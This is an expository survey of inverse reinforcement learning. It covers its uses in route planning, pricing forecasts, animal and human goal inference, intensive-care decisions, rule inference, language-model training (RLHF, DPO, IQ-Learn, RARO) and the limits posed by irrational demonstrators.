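Barnes and colleagues first gave every junction a better starting value, the reward of the best single route from there to the destination. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a network, computes this value efficiently. The backward pass then only has to add the contribution of the other routes. This change alone made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

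They then limited how far the model considers alternatives. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), works as follows:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the value of the best route from each junction.
2. Run the backward pass for only $H$ steps from those values. This gives softmax choice probabilities that take account of alternative routes over the next $H$ turns.
3. Starting from points along the demonstrated route, follow the softmax policy for $H$ turns and the single best route after that.
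4. Compare the roads this uses with the roads the driver used, and adjust the reward as in maximum entropy IRL.

In the earlier town, one road runs directly from A to B, and another runs from A to C, where it splits into two roads to B. All the roads have a reward of 0. With $H=1$, the model compares the direct road with only the best route through C, so a driver at A heads for C with probability 1/2. With $H=2$, the model counts both routes through C, and the probability rises to 2/3. Bayesian IRL also gave 1/2 for this town, and maximum entropy IRL gave 2/3. Barnes and colleagues show that these two methods are special cases of RHIP, with $H=1$ and unlimited $H$ respectively. Setting $H=0$ gives a version of maximum margin planning.

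RHIP gave the most accurate routes with a horizon of ten steps, and at that setting it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. With the same reward model, RHIP matched 50.3% of routes in the test cities, maximum entropy IRL 50.1% and Bayesian IRL 49.9%. The margin-based method matched 46.8%, probably because it handles noisy demonstrations less well. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way to RHIP, considering many options for the next few turns and only a rough idea of the rest, but the accuracy gain was too small to be much evidence of how people think.

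Simplifying the map helped more than any change to the algorithm. Many stretches of road lead to only one other, so the researchers merged each of them with the next. They also split junctions with unusually many exits, because the computer reserves as much memory for every junction as the largest one needs. Together, these two changes made training 2.7 times as fast. The researchers also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. The rewards did worse outside their own region, so a preference inferred in one place may be a poor guide to another. The final training run, spread over many machines, still took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

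### Forecasting what readers will pay for

A company that wants to change its prices needs to know how customers will behave under rules they have never faced. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied this problem in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, using 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. In their model, the state includes the reader's progress and the content of the story so far. At each point the reader can pay for the next episode, wait until it is free, or stop. The reward captures how much the reader enjoys the content and dislikes paying and waiting.

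Lee and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL so that the reward can depend on the action, since paying for an episode and waiting for it are different experiences. Stopping is the anchor action. A neural network can take the episodes' text as input, so they didn't have to decide in advance which features of a story matter.

Lee and colleagues also allowed for different kinds of readers. A single reward fitted to everyone could describe an average reader, somewhat willing to pay and somewhat willing to wait, who doesn't exist. According to the documentation for econirl, a software package that includes the method, an algorithm called expectation-maximisation finds the groups from the pooled records. It alternates between estimating which group each reader probably belongs to and fitting a reward to each group. They found two groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, which together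 account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

Using these rewards, they simulated other rules for access and pricing. Free episodes could lead a reader to buy more later, and longer delays could shift reading towards paid episodes. Pricing episodes by their content raised revenue without reducing overall reading.

Actual rule changes can help check such forecasts. *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, a related study that Sudhir co-wrote, analysed a natural experiment in which a fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes across 10,000 series. Moderate cuts in waiting time could raise revenue, while drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, except among loyal readers of some series. Both studies suggest that waiting times affect sales, but the natural experiment doesn't test the IRL model's numerical predictions. A direct test would fit the model to records from before such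 a change and compare its forecast with what readers then did.

Some forecasts have to be made while the other party is still acting. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for inferring an opponent's cost function, updating the estimate with each new observation. The method builds on guided cost learning, which was used to train a robot to place plates and pour almonds. It outperformed several leading IRL algorithms on benchmark tasks. This is some evidence that it learns quickly, but a real opponent could also change its goals or try to mislead the observer.

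### What a mouse wants in a maze

Neuroscientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what an animal finds rewarding, and they treat accurate predictions of its behaviour only as evidence that the inferred reward is right. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analyses recordings of mice in a dark maze, treating each of its 127 locations as a state. At each location a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at the end of one branch. Another ten were not thirsty, and their maze had no water.

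A thirsty mouse typically goes to the water and then returns home, which a single fixed reward for each location explains badly. Ashwood and colleagues therefore let the reward change during a trip:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a "goal map" that gives a reward to every location, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight on that map at time $t$. For a trip of 20 steps, a separate reward for every location and time would require 2,540 numbers, while two goal maps and their weights require 294. The method also assumes that the weights change gradually, as thirst and tiredness do. It alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, using the softmax model of maximum causal entropy IRL.

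For the thirsty mice, the method produced one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at home. Water mattered more at first, but home mattered more after about six seconds. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map, which Ashwood and colleagues called an "explore" map, had a low reward at home and positive rewards across much of the maze. On trips held back from training, the changing reward predicted the mice's choices much better than maximum entropy IRL with a fixed reward, even when the fixed reward was a neural network.

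The water map is the more convincing result, because the experimenters had made those mice thirsty and knew where the water was. They had no such knowledge to check the explore map against. A mouse might be curious about the maze or want to get away from home for a while.

The timing could also have another explanation. The researchers used only about 200 similar trips for each group, so their timing was probably similar too. If most mice reach the water after about six seconds, a mouse that turns back because it has just drunk looks the same as one whose wish to go home grows with time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) addresses this weakness with a model in which an animal's decisions can depend on what has already happened to it. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) proposes another model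 of changing goals and applies it to mice choosing between two options whose rewards change.

Researchers can use brain recordings to check inferred rewards without relying on predictions of behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice that moved freely around an arena with no food or water to find. It compared these rewards with simultaneous measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in how the brain signals reward. The correlation between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine signal was about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Still, the method had not used the dopamine data to infer the rewards, so this is better evidence than another successful prediction of where the mice went.

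### Inferring beliefs as well as rewards

An animal may behave strangely because it has a false belief. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) drops the usual assumption that a foraging animal's beliefs are correct. It assumes the animal acts optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong, and infers that model together with the rewards.

The method uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot see the state directly. A foraging animal can't see whether a distant food box has refilled, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed and done:

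$$b_t=p(s_t\,|\,o_{1:t},a_{1:t})$$

Here $o$ stands for observations and $a$ for actions. The parameters $\theta=(\theta_r,\theta_t,\theta_o)$ describe the animal's rewards, how it assumes the world changes, and how reliable it assumes its senses are. For any $\theta$, the observer can compute the beliefs the animal would form and how it would act on them. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines the task as finding the most probable $\theta$ from the animal's recorded actions and the states of the world, without access to its beliefs. This gives an estimate of the animal's rewards and what it believed at each moment.

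Suppose an empty box has a 20% chance of refilling each minute, food is worth 1, and an animal returns as soon as the chance of food is worth the effort of the trip. The animal always waits five minutes. If it knows the true refill rate, an effort of 0.65 explains the wait. If it believes the rate is only 10%, an effort of 0.40 explains the wait equally well. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by moving the box closer so that the trip takes half the effort. The animal would then return after two minutes if it knows the true rate, and after three if it believes the rate is 10%.

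A single waiting time therefore isn't enough to determine both the belief and the cost. Inverse rational control needs observations of the animal in varied situations, and a model of the task that limits which beliefs and costs are possible. It also keeps ordinary IRL's strong assumption that the animal makes the best decision it can given its beliefs. If the animal reacts slowly, the method may wrongly infer that it holds a false belief.

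### How people guess each other's goals

Cognitive scientists use the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning to model how people infer each other's goals. When someone walks towards the kitchen, for example, we tend to guess what they want without being told. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people do this by assuming that others plan rationally and working backwards from their actions to their goals.

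Participants watched simple animations of a figure moving through a small map with several possible destinations, and judged where it was heading. In the model, states are positions on the map, actions are moves, and the reward favors reaching the goal by a short path. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each goal, much as it gave a taxi's likely destination partway through a trip.

An observer can infer little about a figure's goal from a detour around a solid wall, but if the wall has a gap, the same detour suggests that the figure wants something else or has changed its mind. Baker and colleagues compared versions of the model with different assumptions about goals, including one in which the figure could change goals partway.

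The model succeeds if its probabilities match people's judgements, even if both are wrong about the figure's goal. A model that was better than people at finding the true goal would be a worse account of how they reason. The results are therefore evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but they don't show that the people being interpreted plan in the way the model assumes.

### Clinicians' priorities in intensive care

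Doctors in intensive care decide when a patient can breathe without a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early can mean having to put it back in, while waiting too long raises the risk of complications. Guidelines list the factors to check but not exactly how to trade them off, which makes the decision a natural candidate for IRL.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied IRL to records from a hospital in Boston. They described a patient's state with 13 measurements, including heart rate, oxygen levels and age, at ten-minute intervals. Each of the eight possible actions paired a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four sedative levels. The reward was a weighted sum of seven terms, such as keeping vital signs within a normal range and removing the ventilator successfully, and they used Bayesian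 IRL to infer the weights. They trained on 566 hospital admissions and tested on another 141.

| Reward weights | Clinicians' actions matched |
|---|---|
| Inferred by IRL | 53.9% |
| All seven equal | 53.5% |
| Three random sets | 14.1% to 23.5% |

The first two rewards predict almost equally well, but Yu and colleagues note that their weights differ a lot. The inferred weights range from 0.02 to 0.28, while each equal weight is about 0.14. From the two largest inferred weights, they conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs in range and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. But a difference of 0.4 percentage points in predictive performance is very little evidence for that conclusion over the view that all seven terms matter equally.

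The paper's broader conclusion, that doctors pay more attention to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen measurements, has a similar problem. It rests on which measurements most influence the learned policy, but the same three (age, heart rate and breathing rate) also most influenced the policy with equal weights, so the inferred weights add nothing to this result. The meaning of the largest weight is also uncertain, because the paper describes it as a penalty for time on the ventilator, but the printed formula adds the term to the reward instead of subtracting it.

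The demonstrations are also a doubtful guide to good care. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a paper on using patients' and doctors' preferences in treatment decisions, points out that IRL assumes clinicians' past actions were optimal or near-optimal. In Yu and colleagues' test, the learned reward described the less successful cases better. The resulting policy matched 63.4% of sedative doses for patients who had to be put back on a ventilator, but only 44.5% for patients whose treatment went smoothly.

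A hospital can't settle these doubts by trying an unproven policy on patients, and medical records don't contain the doctors' true priorities. Researchers could ask doctors to choose between hypothetical cases that the two sets of weights rank differently, which would test the inferred priorities without putting anyone at risk.

### Inferring rules instead of goals

Some of a demonstrator's behavior reflects rules they obey. Suppose a delivery driver never uses the street in front of a hospital, although it is the quickest route. Ordinary IRL would give the street a large negative reward, and an agent trained on that reward might still drive there if it were running late enough. If the driver is following a rule, the agent should not break it, however much time that would save.

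Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers such rules. It usually assumes that the reward is known, for example that the driver wants to save time, and looks for restrictions that explain why the driver doesn't simply maximise it. In the maximum entropy model, a rule reduces the probability of every forbidden route to zero and redistributes that probability among the remaining routes.

Suppose the known reward gives four routes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first goes past the hospital. On ten trips, the driver uses only the second and third. Forbidding the hospital route makes each recorded trip 2.5 times as probable, and all ten together about 9,500 times as probable. Forbidding the fourth route instead would make the ten trips together only 1.7 times as probable, because a driver with no rule would seldom use it anyway. The algorithm therefore adds the hospital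 rule first. It also needs a stopping criterion, since forbidding anything the driver didn't do always improves the fit.

A strict rule of this kind can't survive an exception. If the driver goes past the hospital once, the rule gives that trip a probability of zero, so the algorithm has to reject it. Softer versions infer a cost $c(s,a)$ and assume that the demonstrator keeps its average total within a limit $d$:

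$$\max_\pi\;E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

This can represent a driver who occasionally breaks a rule, or a robot operator who keeps the total force on an object low.

Inferred rules are attractive for safety because they can carry over to tasks with different goals. The hospital street is still off limits when the driver has a new destination. But the driver may have avoided the street because of speed bumps that the known reward leaves out, or may not have known about it. In either case, the algorithm would infer a rule that doesn't exist. Observing the driver on a day when the other routes are closed would help, because a driver who merely dislikes the street would then use it.

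## What part does it play in training language models?

Companies that train language models have the same problem Ng and Russell described for driving. People can recognise a helpful answer, and many can write one, but nobody can write a formula for helpfulness. The most common solution is to infer a reward from people's comparisons of answers. Whether that counts as IRL depends on the definition. Researchers have also applied IRL to demonstrations of good text, mostly with small models.

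### Text generation as an MDP

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Sun and van der Schaar (2025), describes text generation as an MDP in which only the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the language model. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is". The process ends when the model picks an end token or the text reaches a length limit.

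Anyone can compute the result of adding a word to a sentence, so the dynamics are known and involve no chance, which is unusual. This holds only within a single reply, because the next state is uncertain once a user answers or the model calls a software tool.

The state contains everything written so far, so the model never returns to an earlier state and can produce each answer in only one way. This removes some of the ambiguity in IRL. If an observer knows a softmax writer's probabilities and how random its choices are, and the discount factor is 1, the observer can work out how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt. This is possible because the shaping terms cancel over a complete answer, leaving one unknown constant per prompt. The observer still can't tell how the reward is divided among the tokens. The rules for adding words also never change, so the main risk is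 that a reward learned on some prompts fails on others.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and then on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar point out that both stages are behavioural cloning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) continues from there:

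1. **Comparisons.** The model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. Call the preferred answer $y^+$ and the other $y^-$.
2. **Reward model.** A neural network $r(x,y)$ learns to score answers so that the scores predict the choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y^+$ is
$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)]\big)}$$
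and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.
3. **Policy update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise
$$E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

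If people prefer answer B to answer A 80% of the time, B's reward exceeds A's by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, by the same calculation as for the driver who took the motorway on 80 of 100 trips. The comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt's answers only up to a constant, because adding 5 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices. The ambiguity is harmless here because it doesn't change the best policy either.

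Sun and van der Schaar argue that comparisons are easier to collect in large numbers than demonstrations, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. A model trained on comparisons can also surpass the people who would have written the demonstrations.

### Does learning from comparisons count as IRL?

RLHF and IRL from demonstrations differ at each step:

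| | IRL from demonstrations | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | Actions taken while doing the task | Picks between finished answers |
| Usual model of the choices | Softmax over the values of actions, including later rewards | Softmax over the rewards of two answers |
| Inferring the reward | Solve the MDP or find a substitute | Fit a network to labelled pairs |
| Training the policy | Often alternates with updates to the reward | Follows once the reward model is fixed |
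| Skill the person needs | Doing the task | Judging the result |

Sun and van der Schaar say that RLHF can be viewed as a form of IRL because it infers people's underlying objectives from their feedback. Picking an answer is observable behaviour, and the mathematics also supports their view. The Bradley-Terry model is the softmax formula with two options, so an economist would recognise it as a discrete choice model for a single decision.

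The argument against counting RLHF as IRL is that the two learn from different kinds of data. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) distinguish IRL, which learns from demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour, from RLHF, which learns from paired preferences. Even Sun and van der Schaar list preference-based reinforcement learning separately from IRL in their overview of problem settings.

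Inferring a reward is easier from annotators' comparisons than from observed behavior. To learn from a commuter's choice of road, an observer has to separate what the commuter wants from what the commuter expects to happen. An annotator sees two complete answers, so this problem mostly disappears, along with the need to solve an MDP. RLHF shares IRL's aim but avoids much of what makes IRL difficult. The rewards also describe different things. RLHF's reward describes what people approve of in someone else's answer, which may differ from what they pursue when they act, as described by IRL's reward. Either reward may also differ from a person's values.

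### Training on preferences without a reward model

The policy update in RLHF has a known solution. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the softmax policy again, applied to whole answers and weighted by the reference model, with $\beta$ in the role of $\lambda$. Solving for the reward gives

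$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer. However, $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the language model on the comparisons themselves, by minimising the average of

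$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model writes A three times as often as B, and people prefer B 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the trained model writes B 57% of the time, because the preference multiplies the odds of B by 4. With $\beta=0.5$, the preference multiplies the odds by 16, so the model writes B 84% of the time.

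DPO still implies a reward, which anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities. IQ-Learn similarly learns $Q$ and then calculates the reward from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO performed as well as or better than existing forms of RLHF, with almost no tuning. Sun and van der Schaar cite later studies in which carefully tuned RLHF with an explicit reward model did better, although DPO was more stable. The 2023 paper left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model.

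### Imitating text with inverse reinforcement learning

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether IRL could improve on supervised fine-tuning using the same example answers. Their main method was the offline form of IQ-Learn, which combines behavioural cloning with a penalty on large implied rewards. They rewrote it so that setting the penalty's weight to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The tasks included summarising, translating from English to German, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. IQ-Learn scored as well as ordinary fine-tuning or slightly better, and it made the T5 models' answers noticeably more varied. When the researchers trained on a small part of one summarising dataset, ordinary fine-tuning overfitted but IQ-Learn did not. GAIL, the adversarial method,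 had to start from a fine-tuned T5 model and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

IQ-Learn required modestly more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, taking 1,355 milliseconds per update on the largest T5 model compared with 1,031. Having the model generate its own text during training would add another 1,823 milliseconds. In a test on a smaller T5 model, doing so made answers more varied but barely improved the task score. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the score improved so little because the model cannot delete a wrong token. A model writing a single reply has to continue from its mistake, so it cannot practise recovering from it as a robot can.

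The researchers also checked whether the inferred rewards reflected the quality of the text, using a version of IQ-Learn that trained partly on the model's own outputs. The rank correlation between reward and the usual automatic score was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards from ordinary fine-tuning had almost no correlation with the scores. These figures suggest that IRL can extract some information about quality from examples alone. But the summary and translation scores mostly measure overlap with a reference text, so they are limited evidence about what readers want.

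### Reconstructing a trained model's reward

IRL can also treat a language model as the demonstrator. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language. Because they had chosen the reward, they could compare it with the one IRL recovered.

Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from before the training, then used a maximum margin method to find a reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. They then trained fresh models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before training, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after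 training on the recovered one. The larger model is a weaker test because training on the original reward lowered its probability of toxic output only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

The usual ambiguity appeared here. In one run, eight versions of the recovered reward classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what a model was trained to do.

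The researchers also sorted the examples by toxicity beforehand, so the method only had to learn a distinction they had chosen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that IRL could find an objective nobody suspected. To audit an unfamiliar model this way, someone would first have to guess which property to test.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer. When a program can check the answer, developers can train this behaviour with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, for example by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No program can check an essay or a financial analysis in this way, but there are plenty of good examples of both.

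Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use IRL to train a language model on expert answers that come without the reasoning behind them. Ordinary fine-tuning would have to add up the probability of each answer over every possible chain of reasoning, which is not feasible. Their method, RARO, instead trains a critic that sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question and tries to identify the expert's. The model earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. One language model plays both roles, and the critic also reasons before deciding.

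In an earlier version, the critic judged one answer at a time and, as in GAIL, stopped giving useful rewards as the model approached the expert's level. Letting the critic compare two answers and declare a tie made training more stable.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models. The tasks were Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, a set of general mathematics problems called DeepMath, and writing poems. For poetry, the figures are the percentage of poems that GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred to the expert's:

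| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

RARO came closest to matching training with verifiable rewards on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. This fits Ng and Russell's argument that a reward can be simpler than the behaviour it explains. The gap was larger on DeepMath, where checking an answer can mean solving the problem again. Poetry is the kind of task RARO is meant for, but the evidence there is weaker because no people judged the poems. Cai and colleagues didn't compare RARO with RLHF, so the results don't show whether an expert's examples are more useful than people's comparisons.

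*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapted adversarial IRL to score reasoning, using examples that include the expert's reasoning. The study trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, medical questions and general science questions. The learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but this count favours IRL because it uses the best of three versions of the method for each combination. Accuracy depended heavily on the version. For one model on school mathematics, it was 85.8% with a reward based only on the end of the reasoning, 38.4% with a reward for every token, and 70.1% with fine-tuning.

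Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external verifier, but it counts the model's reasoning as good if the final answer matches the expert's, which is close to checking the answer.

Higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that a learned reward identifies good reasoning. Sun and van der Schaar cite studies in which even spurious rewards improved mathematical performance, apparently by teaching models a better format. Fanconi and colleagues' other two tests are more informative. In the first, they used the reward to select one of 16 answers written by each model, which worked better than selecting at random in 26 of 27 settings. In the second, they inserted a single error into correct reasoning. The largest drop in reward came within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

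Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Right in the Right Way* combines verifiable rewards with human demonstrations. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* trains a judge and a model together on reference answers. The model's only reward is the judge's estimate of whether an answer is a reference answer.

### Where developers get their rewards

When language models are trained to reason, the reward appears to come mainly from answers that can be checked. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the method of choice and cites 2026 reports by Microsoft AI, the Kimi team and DeepSeek. This is a second-hand account of the three developers' methods and doesn't establish whether any of them also infers rewards from demonstrations.

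Preferences are still useful where correctness is only part of what makes an answer good. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* studies such tasks, where training objectives can include preferences and style as well as correctness. It found that the verifier agreeing most with the answer key did not always produce the best model, although very weak verifiers could do harm. Cai and colleagues describe another option, proposed by Gunjal and colleagues, in which a language model scores answers against a rubric.

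Supervised fine-tuning is already an established way to train language models on demonstrations. The case for using IRL instead is strongest for tasks with many good examples but no reliable way to check the model's answers. Cai and colleagues experimented with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they list scaling to state-of-the-art models as future work.

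## What goes wrong when the demonstrator is not as rational as the model assumes?

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer must assume a rule by which the reward produced the behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Bayesian IRL and maximum causal entropy IRL allow only random mistakes, which become rarer the more reward they lose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call such a rule a behavioural model, and call it misspecified if the demonstrator chooses in some other way.

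People give in to temptation, hold false beliefs and misjudge odds, and they repeatedly err in the same direction. This causes errors in the inferred reward that add to the shaping ambiguity, which remains even when the demonstrator is perfectly rational.

### The donut shop on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, worked through a case of temptation. Alice sets out for lunch on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but the path passes a donut shop and she goes in. Another branch of the same shop is closer to her starting point, so her trip is inefficient whichever meal she wanted. An observer who assumes softmax choice has to explain part of the trip as a random slip. If most of Alice's trips end with donuts, this observer will conclude that she prefers donuts.

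Evans and colleagues also consider that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, who divides the value of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1+kd$. Someone who discounts this way can switch their preference between two outcomes as both get closer. For example, with $k=1$ per day, they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Suppose the donut shop is three minutes along Alice's path and the café is two minutes further. A donut is worth 1 to her, a meal at the café is worth 2, and $k=1$ per minute.

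| Where Alice is | Value of a donut | Value of the café's meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| At the donut shop's door | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

For example, Alice sets out to eat at a café, but when she reaches the door of a donut shop on the way, a donut seems better and she buys one. She would do this if the café's meal were worth anything between 1.5 and 3 donuts to her. An observer who assumes her mistakes are random infers that she prefers donuts, while one who allows for hyperbolic discounting can infer that she values the café's meal more.

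Evans and colleagues call Alice a "Naive" discounter because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, a "Sophisticated" discounter with similar preferences, foresees that she would change her mind too, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

The researchers wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. Given three trips by one person, two ending with donuts and one at the café, it put the probability that the person prefers the café at 59%. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this doesn't show that most people reason this way. In another experiment, participants who had no information about earlier trips or what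 the person knew favoured explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences over temptation, so even human judges need background knowledge to recognise a lapse.

### More data and more confidence

Recording more lunches makes the observer more confident in the mistake. Suppose the observer assumes that Alice would enter the donut shop 80% of the time if she preferred donuts and 20% of the time if she preferred the café. Each visit multiplies the odds in favour of donuts by four, so ten visits multiply them by about a million. If Alice prefers the café but is a hyperbolic discounter who gives in each day as she passes the donut shop, the observer becomes almost certain that she prefers donuts.

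Meanwhile, the observer's predictions of where Alice will eat get better, so testing them on held-out trips wouldn't reveal the error. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Separating what people want from how well they choose

An observer might try to infer the behavioural model from the data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't determine both. They call the behavioural model a planner, $p$, which takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p,R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For the commuter who always takes the side streets, at least three pairs work:

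- a rational planner, with a reward that penalises minutes and jams
- an anti-rational planner that always picks the worst option, with a reward that favours minutes and jams
- a planner that ignores the reward and takes the side streets, with a reward of zero everywhere.

The same construction works for any policy, and a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward is compatible with every reward. Watching the commuter in a second world can remove the shaping ambiguity but not this one, because an anti-rational driver who loves jams would switch to the widened ring road in exactly the cases where a rational driver who hates them would.

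A machine cannot avoid this problem by hedging between possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the largest possible. Take the reward $R$ for which the best and worst policies differ most in value. The best policy for $-R$ is the worst for $R$, so the machine's shortfalls under $R$ and $-R$ add up to that difference, and one of them must be at least half of it.

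### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The anti-rational driver seems absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains the policy also produces it, by applying the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
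2. A planner that ignores the reward needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. It is therefore close to the simplest explanation possible.
3. A reasonable account of a person also has to state which of their actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. This is information that the policy doesn't contain, so the reasonable account is longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly. They offer the third as a conjecture with qualitative support. In one study, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify such effects exactly. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, and they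 change their minds when someone presents the question differently.

The conjecture could be false. If the brain contains something like a compact set of goals and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include both, and the reasonable account would be about as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity would not be enough to identify the reasonable account, because two changes of sign turn any pair $(p,R)$ into its anti-rational counterpart.

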